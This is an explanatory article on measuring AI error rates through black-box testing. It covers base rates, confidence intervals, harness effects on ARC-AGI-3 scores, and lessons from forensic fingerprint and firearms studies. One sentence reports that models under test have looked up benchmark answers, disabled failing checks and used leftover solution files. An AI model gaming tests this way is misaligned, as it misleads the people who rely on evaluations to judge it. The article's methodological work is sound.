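# Measuring the error rates of AI systems by black-box testing

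## What is a measured error rate?

A measured error rate is the share of test cases in which a system gave a wrong or harmful result. Testers usually measure the error rate of an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a black-box test, in which they give the system inputs and score its outputs without considering how it works inside. The method is older than modern AI, and forensic scientists also use it to measure how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes.

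A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers how it will answer a given request. So developers, customers and regulators test it from the outside and use the result to support a claim, such as that the model can write working software or that a filter catches most requests for help with weapons. Most of the difficulty lies in details that a percentage alone leaves out.

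A trial is one independent unit of testing. It may be a single prompt, an attempt at a long task, or a whole campaign by people who try to make the system misbehave. A judge (a person, a program or another AI model) scores each trial against a standard. For a multiple-choice question, the standard is the correct answer, called the ground truth. Open-ended tasks often have no single correct answer, so evaluators write down criteria that an acceptable output must meet (Singapore AISI, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, 2026).

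Even one prompt can have an error rate, because the same system may answer it well one time and badly the next. Models usually pick their words partly at random. Turning that randomness down to zero does not remove all the variation, because the way a provider batches requests can also change the output, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

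A detector that sorts cases into harmful and harmless can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, so a specificity of 99% means a false-positive rate of 1%.

All of these are estimates, so a system that makes three errors in 100 trials may have a true error rate above or below 3%. Testers therefore calculate a confidence interval, a range around the observed rate, usually at the 95% level. If they repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. For three errors in 100 trials, one standard method gives a range from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

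### Why the mix of cases matters

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% is run on 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or 8.7%. The detector is working properly, but harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the harmless cases is far more than 95% of the harmful ones. In general, if s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the share of harmful cases (the base rate), the share of alarms that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

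In a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases, the same detector raises 480 alarms, of which 475 (99%) are right. That percentage is about eleven times what it would be in real use. For half the alarms to be right at the real base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,050. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the detector classifies 99.0% of the 100,000 cases correctly, while a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.9%.

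Whether 999 false alarms are too many depends on what each alarm triggers. A reviewer who spends a minute on each alarm gets through all 1,094 in about 18 hours, which may be worthwhile for 95 real catches. The false alarms look much worse if every alarm locks a user's account. Singapore AISI makes a similar point about choosing metrics. A hiring tool may need high recall (another name for sensitivity) to avoid missing deserving candidates, while precision, the share of alarms that are right, may matter more for content moderation.

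### What a testable claim has to state

Hardly any test result could contradict the claim "The model refuses dangerous requests", because whoever makes it can always reply that the tester used the wrong version or the wrong requests. To make the claim testable, they have to specify six things. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | Assistant A, version 4.2, with the developer's standing instructions of 1 September and the input filter on |
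| Task | Answering single typed questions in English about toxic chemicals |
| Deployment distribution (the mix of inputs and conditions in real use) | A random sample of the August questions that two chemists labelled as requests for help with a weapon |
| Definition of error | The reply contains a step that would help to make the weapon, in the view of two chemists who apply written criteria |
| Rate with uncertainty | 8 errors in 1,000 trials: 0.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 1.6% |
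| Test conditions | Default settings, one attempt per question, no rewording after a refusal |

The claim is now much narrower and no longer covers questions in French, long conversations, or a user who rewords the request twenty times. It also needs to be reported with the rate at which the assistant refuses harmless chemistry questions, because a system that refused everything would score 0%. If the assistant refused 40 of 1,000 harmless questions, that rate would be 4.0%, with an interval from 2.9% to 5.4%.

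The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record which company served the model, because two providers can run the same model with different limits on text length or with less precise arithmetic, which can materially change its capabilities. Evaluators should also state whether the safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get around them.

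Even a carefully measured error rate can be used to support a claim that is too broad. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. They find that a high score largely supports the claim that a system can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences needs more evidence, since the set contains no medicine, engineering or open-ended questions. They find little support for the claim that the system is capable of "general graduate-level reasoning". Jo and Wilson (2025) explain in *Position* that inferring a capability from a score depends on assumptions, often unstated, about what it means to be capable at the task.

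Sometimes evaluators can't defend an absolute figure and have to rely on a comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on building organised arguments that a system is safe, separates absolute claims, such as that a system is "acceptably safe" for a stated purpose, from marginal claims, such as that it is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse tests. Marginal claims are easier to support, but they are worth little if the previous version wasn't safe enough.

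### The tested object is a whole system

The "system version" row deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model. Here it passes the model each screen of a game, returns the model's moves and controls what the model can remember between turns.

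The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for each level the AI completes, the scorers divide the number of actions a human reference player needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. If the human took 10 actions and the AI 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. Later levels count more, and the total is an average over all the games (55 in the set for commercial models). Because this total is not the share of games solved, Astra's score of 62.7% does not imply an error rate of 37.3%.

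The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

The two headline figures also differ in how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". At max, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. At high, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, and with reasoning effort at "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

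ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences between these scores may be due to chance. For example, Astra scored lower on the Standard harness at "low" effort (17.5%) than at "none", but one run at each setting is not enough to tell whether that difference is real. The gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points across all six reasoning settings, which is too large and consistent to plausibly be due to chance.

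OpenAI had found a likely cause two months before, with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after two changes. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It had also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

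ARC Prize treats the two Astra scores as answers to separate questions, so neither is the true one. One question is how models compare through an identical interface, and the other is how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. A customer who will use those tools should probably care more about the second. People go wrong when they compare one kind of score with the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* finds that a widely repeated comparison did this, setting Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The news site admits that it had printed the comparison itself. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives 99.9% among its opening claims without naming the harness there.

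### Why failures prove less than successes

Results with different harnesses also show that failing a test doesn't prove a model incapable of the task. In tests by ARC-AGI-3's designers, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game, but 97.1% when it used a harness built by a team at Duke University. A tester who had stopped after the first score would have wrongly concluded that the model could not play the game. On a second game, the model scored 0.0% both with and without that harness, but it might succeed with a different set-up.

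*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities but no upper bound. One verified success is enough to show that a system can do a task, but a system that fails every attempt may still be capable of it, because testers have no principled way to know that they have got the best out of it. The paper's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory fault in software, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, put different software around the same model, which then exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

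Success has to be verified because a system can pass a test by luck or by cheating. To limit luck, ARC-AGI-3 aims for levels that random play beats no more than once in 10,000 tries, though it allows more luck on the easy opening levels. As for cheating, models under test have looked up benchmark answers online, disabled the checks they were failing and found solution files left in the test environment.

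Doing something once is also different from being able to do it in the ordinary sense. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One success does not establish that, and a customer who wants dependable work needs to know how often the system succeeds. An attacker may not need to know this, because one working exploit is enough for someone who can run a model a thousand times and check each result.

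A single verified harmful output refutes a safety claim such as "this system never does that", but no number of harmless outputs can prove it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Failures are still evidence that a system lacks a capability, but how strong that evidence is remains disputed. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failure to bring out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the system lacks it. That seems too strict when the test is very easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, acknowledges that evaluators may treat a poor result on an easy test as a clear sign of weakness. For full credit, developers must state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or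 absent, and whether they chose those ranges before or after running the test.

Evidence that testers tried hard to find a model's abilities also helps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks, supported partly by a record of the testers' efforts, including extra training of the model on the task itself. According to the template, such training can still miss a latent ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept a limited version of the argument for misuse by people, where testers need only be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, but they doubt that current testers are. They do not extend the argument to a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester had found.

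Testers can therefore defend a claim that a capability is absent only if they tie it to the conditions of their search. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) includes this condition in its list of safety claims, one of which is the absence of a worrying capability "under a stated evaluation regime". For example, testers can report that they made 500 attempts with specific tools and a specific budget and got no working exploit, rather than that the model cannot write exploits. Another team can then repeat the search or improve on it with a better harness.

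## What did forensic science learn from black-box studies?

Fingerprint and firearms examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with one from a known finger or gun, and decide whether the two have the same source. They rely largely on judgment, which nobody can inspect directly, so forensic scientists give them black-box tests. Forensic scientists started this testing late, and they have argued about the results in public because courts convict people partly on examiners' decisions.

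### Why US courts ask about error rates

Under an older test, from Frye v. United States (1923), judges admitted scientific evidence if the method was generally accepted in its field, which left the decision largely to that field's experts. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test in federal courts, and that trial judges must check for themselves whether a method is scientifically valid. Judges should ordinarily consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is (the Court set no maximum), whether standards control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

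Rule 702 of the Federal Rules governs expert testimony. As it stood in 2016, the expert's knowledge had to help the court, and the testimony had to rest on sufficient facts and come from "reliable principles and methods". The expert also had to have applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case. (A proposed Rule 707 would extend such conditions to some machine-generated evidence.)

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised President Obama, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council left decisions about admissibility to judges and tried to explain what a scientist would mean by "reliable".

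Forensic science distinguishes foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied concerns a particular case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method, must have followed it in that case, and must show that the samples in the studies resemble the evidence. For example, an examiner with a smudged partial thumbprint can't rely on an error rate measured on clear prints.

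Some methods, such as DNA analysis of a sample from one person, have fixed steps, and scientists can measure the accuracy of each step. Fingerprint examiners, however, choose for themselves which features to compare, how much weight to give each one, and how much similarity is enough. PCAST concluded that researchers can validate such a method only with black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples and researchers who know the right answers count the mistakes.

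Practitioners had offered other grounds for trust, and many cited their experience. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That figure is correct only if the bureau learned of every mistake. Some researchers tried instead to prove that no two objects leave the same marks. One examined 39 running shoes that a single runner had worn over eight years and found small differences between their treads. But nearly any two objects differ if someone looks closely enough, and a court needs to know how often examiners miss the difference.

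### The fingerprint and firearms studies

The table gives the main results PCAST relied on. All concern false positives, in which an examiner declared a match between samples from different sources. The rates exclude comparisons the examiner called inconclusive.

| Study | False positives among conclusive answers | Observed rate | Upper 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
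| Miami-Dade police, fingerprints (2014) | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Four "closed-set" studies, firearms | 2 of 10,207 | 0.02% | 0.06% (1 in 1,612) |
| Miami-Dade police, firearms (2013) | 4 of 192 | 2.1% | 4.7% (1 in 21) |
| Ames Laboratory, firearms (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% | 2.2% (1 in 46) |

The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. PCAST wanted jurors to hear this figure because the main danger in court is understating the risk of a false match. In an online experiment, mock jurors had estimated that risk at about 1 in 5.5 million for fingerprints.

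In the FBI study, 169 examiners each judged 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million prints for ones that resembled the crime-scene print, as police do when they look for a suspect. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again and made no false positives in 476 conclusive comparisons of non-matching prints. The researchers had given four of the pairs to examiners who had judged them wrongly in the first round, and nobody repeated the error. So at least some of the errors were lapses that the same examiner would not always make.

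The Miami-Dade fingerprint study had easier non-matching pairs but a false-positive rate about 25 times as high. The study reported that 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical, but this was not certain. Without those 35, the rate falls to 0.7% and the upper bound to 1.4%, though clerical errors can also send someone to prison. PCAST reported both rates but rejected the lower one as a measure of validity, because researchers who discard errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good.

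Firearms examiners had long claimed near-perfect accuracy, and closed-set studies seemed to support them. In these studies, examiners matched bullets or cartridge cases to a small group of guns that always included the right one. They could get every answer right by choosing the closest match, and they could use each answer to narrow down the rest, which the director of the Defense Forensic Science Center compared to solving a Sudoku. In real cases the right gun may be missing, and then the closest match is wrong.

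The Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory with no link to law enforcement, removed those hints. It gave each of 218 examiners 15 separate problems. Each problem was to compare one cartridge case with three from a known gun. The examiners did not know that in ten of the 15, the known gun had not fired the first case. The false-positive rate was about 78 times the rate in the closed-set studies. In the Miami-Dade firearms study, where the right gun was missing for two of the 15 samples, the rate was about 106 times the closed-set rate.

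PCAST concluded that fingerprint analysis was foundationally valid, though with a substantial false-positive rate. Firearms analysis fell short of that standard because only the Ames study had a suitable design. PCAST found bitemark analysis far from valid. In a 2010 test, certified bitemark examiners wrongly matched 17% of bites to one of three people when none of the three had made them.

### The objections, and PCAST's reply

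In comments on the report dated the day of its release, the FBI accused the panel of inventing its own criteria without showing that scientists accepted them, and of applying them inconsistently. The bureau also complained that the panel did not say how many studies are enough and left out numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria.

PCAST (2017) replied to its critics in an addendum the following January. It had asked them for the studies they said it had missed and received 26 written responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. None contained another well-designed black-box study of firearms analysis. The Justice Department, which had also said that PCAST left out studies, said in late December that it had none to add. The panel now said that there should be at least two studies, so that one could confirm the other.

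That answers the complaint about missing studies, but the charge of inconsistency is partly fair. The two fingerprint studies that passed together reported error rates that differed by a factor of 25, so they don't confirm each other well. The Ames study, which failed because it was the only one, reported a rate between theirs. A second study adds evidence, but the minimum of two is a convention. The panel also required that people with no stake in the outcome run or oversee each study, and it acknowledged that the FBI's own fingerprint study did not meet this condition.

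Some firearms specialists defended tests in which examiners sort a whole set of samples, because examiners often begin real cases by sorting the ammunition from the scene. PCAST replied that examiners in court testify about a different question, whether a bullet came from a particular gun. A committee of fingerprint specialists worried that black-box studies would use up money needed to develop objective methods. PCAST largely agreed for methods whose accuracy was already known, but insisted that nobody should testify using an untested method in the meantime.

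Most of this debate concerned human judgment, but the addendum also describes a dispute over software. In a New York murder case, two competing programs for analysing mixed DNA gave different results on whether a small part of a sample, roughly 1%, came from the defendant. The developer of one program told the panel that testing was unnecessary because his mathematical approach could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST disagreed. The mathematics may be sound, but a program also relies on assumptions about what DNA profiles look like, and only tests on a range of samples can show whether those assumptions hold. The judge excluded the software evidence because the software had not been tested enough.

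In a later statement, the Department of Justice called three of the panel's claims "fundamentally incorrect": that comparing forensic patterns belongs to metrology, the science of measurement; that validation requires every item on a fixed list of design criteria; and that only suitable black-box studies can establish error rates. On metrology, the department cited the field's standard vocabulary, which restricts measurement to properties whose size can be expressed as a number. Examiners look at patterns and state their conclusions in words, such as "source exclusion", so by that definition they do not measure anything.

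The department may well be right about the word, but error rates are still needed, because a conclusion in words can be wrong and researchers can count how often it is. The department's legal argument is stronger. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Supreme Court declined to make judges distinguish scientific from other expert knowledge, and the official commentary on Rule 702 accepts that experience alone can be enough for an expert to testify. A court may therefore lawfully admit a method whose error rate is unknown, but the jury will then have little idea how much weight to give it.

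### Who took part, and who didn't answer

The report prompted many new black-box studies. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) examined how researchers had chosen the participants. As far as Khan and Carriquiry could find, every study had used volunteers. Volunteers often differ from people who decline to take part, and examiners who are unsure of their skills have an obvious reason to decline.

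Some studies narrowed the pool further. A later firearms study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory admitted only qualified, active examiners who belonged to the main professional association and worked in accredited public crime laboratories in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry checked the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a legal database for two of these conditions and found that only 38% were both current members of the association and public employees. They note that the 60 are not a representative sample either, but the CVs show that some expert witnesses would not have qualified for the study. Since accredited laboratories have to test their examiners' competence, the excluded examiners may well make more mistakes.

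Participants also left questions unanswered, and researchers calculated error rates from the answers they had. This can bias the error rates if skipping questions is related to accuracy. Khan and Carriquiry found evidence that examiners who made a disproportionate share of the errors also skipped a disproportionate share of the questions. Statisticians call such data "not missing at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing depends on something the researchers cannot see, such as whether it would have been wrong.

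Suppose 100 examiners each receive ten comparisons. Ninety of them answer all ten and are wrong 1% of the time. The other ten examiners would be wrong 20% of the time, but they answer only half of their comparisons. If everyone had answered every comparison, there would have been 29 errors in 1,000, or 2.9%. The researchers instead see 19 errors in 950, or 2.0%. A larger study with the same pattern would still find a rate of about 2.0%, and the researchers would be more confident in it even though it is too low.

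### When errors cluster

An average error rate can also differ greatly from the rates of individual examiners. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives. Each examiner had ten comparisons with the wrong gun, so those five were wrong about 40% of the time. The other 213 made two errors in roughly 2,130 comparisons, or about 0.1%. Hardly anyone had an error rate near the published 1.5%, and a defendant would want to know which kind of examiner had handled the evidence. PCAST therefore wanted each examiner to take regular proficiency tests on realistic samples. It also quoted the president of a leading testing company, who said, "Easy tests are favored by the community."

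Clustering also affects the confidence bound, because the usual calculation treats every comparison as independent. Ten answers from one careless examiner carry less information than ten answers from ten examiners, so the 2.2% bound understates the uncertainty in the Ames study. Statisticians have corrections for this.

The Justice Department made a similar assumption when it argued that if a second examiner checks the first, their error rates can be multiplied. At the FBI study's rate of 1 in 604, two examiners would then agree on a false match about once in 365,000 comparisons. But some pairs of prints are hard for everyone, so the second examiner is more likely than usual to get a pair wrong if the first did. A blind check probably helps, since most examiners were right about five of the six pairs that produced false positives in the FBI study. PCAST accepted this but found no study that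 had measured how much it helps.

### Is "inconclusive" an error?

Examiners may answer "inconclusive" when they cannot decide, and researchers have never agreed on how to score that answer. According to Khan and Carriquiry, studies almost always count it as correct. Collaborative Testing Services, a company that runs proficiency tests, counted it as an error until about 1998. The company seems to have changed its policy partly because error rates in firearms tests were high.

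In the Ames study, examiners made 2,178 comparisons between samples from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared one in 22 and answered "inconclusive" in 735. The error rate depends on whether the inconclusive answers are counted as correct, counted as errors or excluded.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Errors | Comparisons counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
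| Count as correct | 22 | 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave out | 22 | 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count as errors | 757 | 2,178 | 34.8% |

The highest rate is more than 34 times the lowest, though both are calculated from the same answers. PCAST left out inconclusive answers because prosecutors normally use only definite conclusions against a defendant. It gave an extreme example of how counting them as correct can mislead. If examiners answer "inconclusive" 990 times in 1,000 and are wrong the other ten times, the error rate is 1%, even though every definite answer is wrong. A 2005 FBI firearms study came close to this problem. Examiners made no false positives in 704 comparisons between different guns, but they reached a conclusion in only about 18.

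Counting every inconclusive answer as an error is too harsh, because some marks are too damaged for anyone to judge. Leaving them all out is probably too lenient, because examiners who know they are taking a test can answer "inconclusive" on the hard items and then reach a definite conclusion on similar evidence in a real case. If a competent examiner should have decided even a tenth of the 735 inconclusive answers, the Ames error rate would be 4.4%. Researchers should at least publish all three counts, as the Ames researchers did, so that readers can calculate the rate that fits their purpose.

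### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The dispute over inconclusive answers applies almost unchanged to AI, because models refuse questions, run out of time and return answers that the scoring program cannot read. Testers have to decide before the test how to count these outcomes and afterwards report how many there were, especially because long or difficult tasks are the most likely to time out. They also face the Miami-Dade problem when they find that some failures came from the software around the model. Fixing the software and rerunning the whole test may be justified, but deleting only the failures biases the error rate downwards.

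Multiple-choice benchmarks such as GPQA have the same weakness as the closed-set studies, because the right answer is always among the options. A model can do well by picking the most plausible option, but users don't supply options when they type in a question. A developer who infers a low error rate from a lack of complaints repeats the mistake that produced the figure of one in 11 million.

Testing AI systems largely avoids the problem of relying on volunteers, because a model cannot decline to take part, although its developer can refuse access or choose which version to submit. Ames needed 218 people to collect 2,178 comparisons between different guns, whereas an AI tester can ask a single system that many questions a hundred times each. Repetition lets the tester separate random lapses from questions that the system nearly always gets wrong. The FBI's researchers could attempt this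 only on a small scale, by inviting examiners back months later.

Testing one system also brings foundational validity and validity as applied closer together. A fingerprint study gives an average over many examiners, and the examiner in a given case may be much better or worse than that. Customers of an AI company can use the same system that the testers measured, though they still have to ask whether their own cases resemble the test. But every copy of a model has the same faults, so a fault in a popular model affects all its users at once, whereas a careless examiner affects only one laboratory's cases. For the same reason, a second copy of the model is a poor check on the first.

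Forensic error rates also stay valid longer than those of AI systems. Examiners change their methods slowly, so PCAST could still use the FBI's 2011 study five years later. An AI company can replace a model overnight and keep the same product name, and the old error rate may not apply to the new model.

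## How precise is an error rate from a limited number of tests?

A system that makes 3 errors in 100 trials might easily make 1 or 6 in another 100. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one.

To derive it, score each trial 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let p be the true error rate. A score of 1 has probability p and lies 1 − p away from the average. A score of 0 has probability 1 − p and lies p away. The average squared distance, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of errors in n trials has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number of errors by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

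standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Testers don't know the true error rate p, so they use the observed rate in its place. For 3 errors in 100 trials, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

When the number of tests is large, the observed rate roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve, by the central limit theorem. It then falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 3 errors in 100 tests, that gives −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative error rates.

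### When the normal approximation fails

The approximation breaks down when errors are few, even if trials are many. In any test of 14 or more trials, one, two or three errors give a lower limit below zero. With no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the error rate were known exactly. Yet a system with a true error rate of 1% would make no errors in 37% of 100-trial tests, so error-free results need a separate method for bounding the error rate.

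Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but don't give a safe minimum number of questions, because it depends on the case.

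Two better intervals have been in use since the 1920s and 1930s. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed rate. If r is the observed rate and z is 1.96, its limits are:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval is called exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its upper limit is the error rate at which a tester would get the observed number of errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which a tester would get that number or more only 2.5% of the time. A computer can find both limits by trial and error or with a standard function.

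| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 3 in 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| 6 in 10 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, so it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for that reason. The extra width seems acceptable when the result supports a safety claim, because the mistake to avoid there is overconfidence. PCAST's upper bounds for forensic examiners are slightly lower than the method in the table would give, because they put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. For 3 errors in 100, that bound is 7.6%.

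Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples from the test results and measures how much the average varies. This doesn't solve the problem, because if the test results contain no errors, neither will any of the new samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of small test and found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly all of them. He strongly advises against using them for tests with fewer than 100 items, and recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong scores.

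### Three successes in ten runs

Small samples are common when each trial is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

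The observed success rate of Mythos Preview is twice as high, but the exact intervals are about 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%. Their overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, since two intervals can overlap slightly when the difference is real. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, compares the two success rates directly. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time, so ten runs each are too few to rank them.

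A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely still gives a 90% probability that Mythos Preview is better on this range. Someone who had to choose today could reasonably act on that, but it is too weak to justify announcing a winner in a publication.

The same caution applies to changes over time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that a few weeks earlier AISI had counted 3 successes in 10 for Mythos Preview and 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 is no stronger evidence of improvement than the gap between the two models. But the new checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, and this gave AISI another reason to think it was better.

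### New questions or repeated runs?

All ten attempts at "The Last Ones" attack the same simulated network. More attempts would show how often a model succeeds on that network, but not how it would do on a different one. A benchmark average has both kinds of uncertainty, because some questions are harder than others and a model's answers to the same question vary.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. The score on a question equals the model's average score on that question, x, plus a random deviation whose variance is σ². If a tester asks n independent questions K times each, the variance of the overall average is:

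(variance of x between questions + average σ² / K) / n

Repeating questions reduces only the σ² part of the variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. Asking each question twice removes a third of the total variance and asking four times removes half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds.

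Some testers set the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero to avoid randomness in its answers. Miller advises against this unless users will run the model that way. At zero, the model would always get right a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. In his even-spread example, this triples the variance between questions, and in another example it also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. For tests that need only a one-word answer, a better method is to score the probability that the model assigns to the correct word, if the provider discloses it.

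Whether differences between questions count as uncertainty depends on what the tester wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, so only the randomness of the answers matters. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions like them, so the benchmark's questions are a sample and their differences add uncertainty too.

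The table applies Miller's even spread of difficulty to an imaginary benchmark of 300 questions.

| Answers per question | Standard error of benchmark accuracy | Standard error of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 points |

A tester who can afford 1,200 answers would do better to ask 1,200 different questions once each, which brings the standard error of generalized accuracy down to 1.4 points. Repeating questions is still useful when new ones are expensive. AISI faces this problem when estimating the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It accounts for variation between tasks and between runs by resampling both, but only six of its tasks last eight hours or more, and further runs on those six can't show how a model would do on other tasks of that length.

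Keller and colleagues tested 22 commercial models on GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They analysed the answers with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the odds of a correct answer. The method is called "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers to estimate and difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions.

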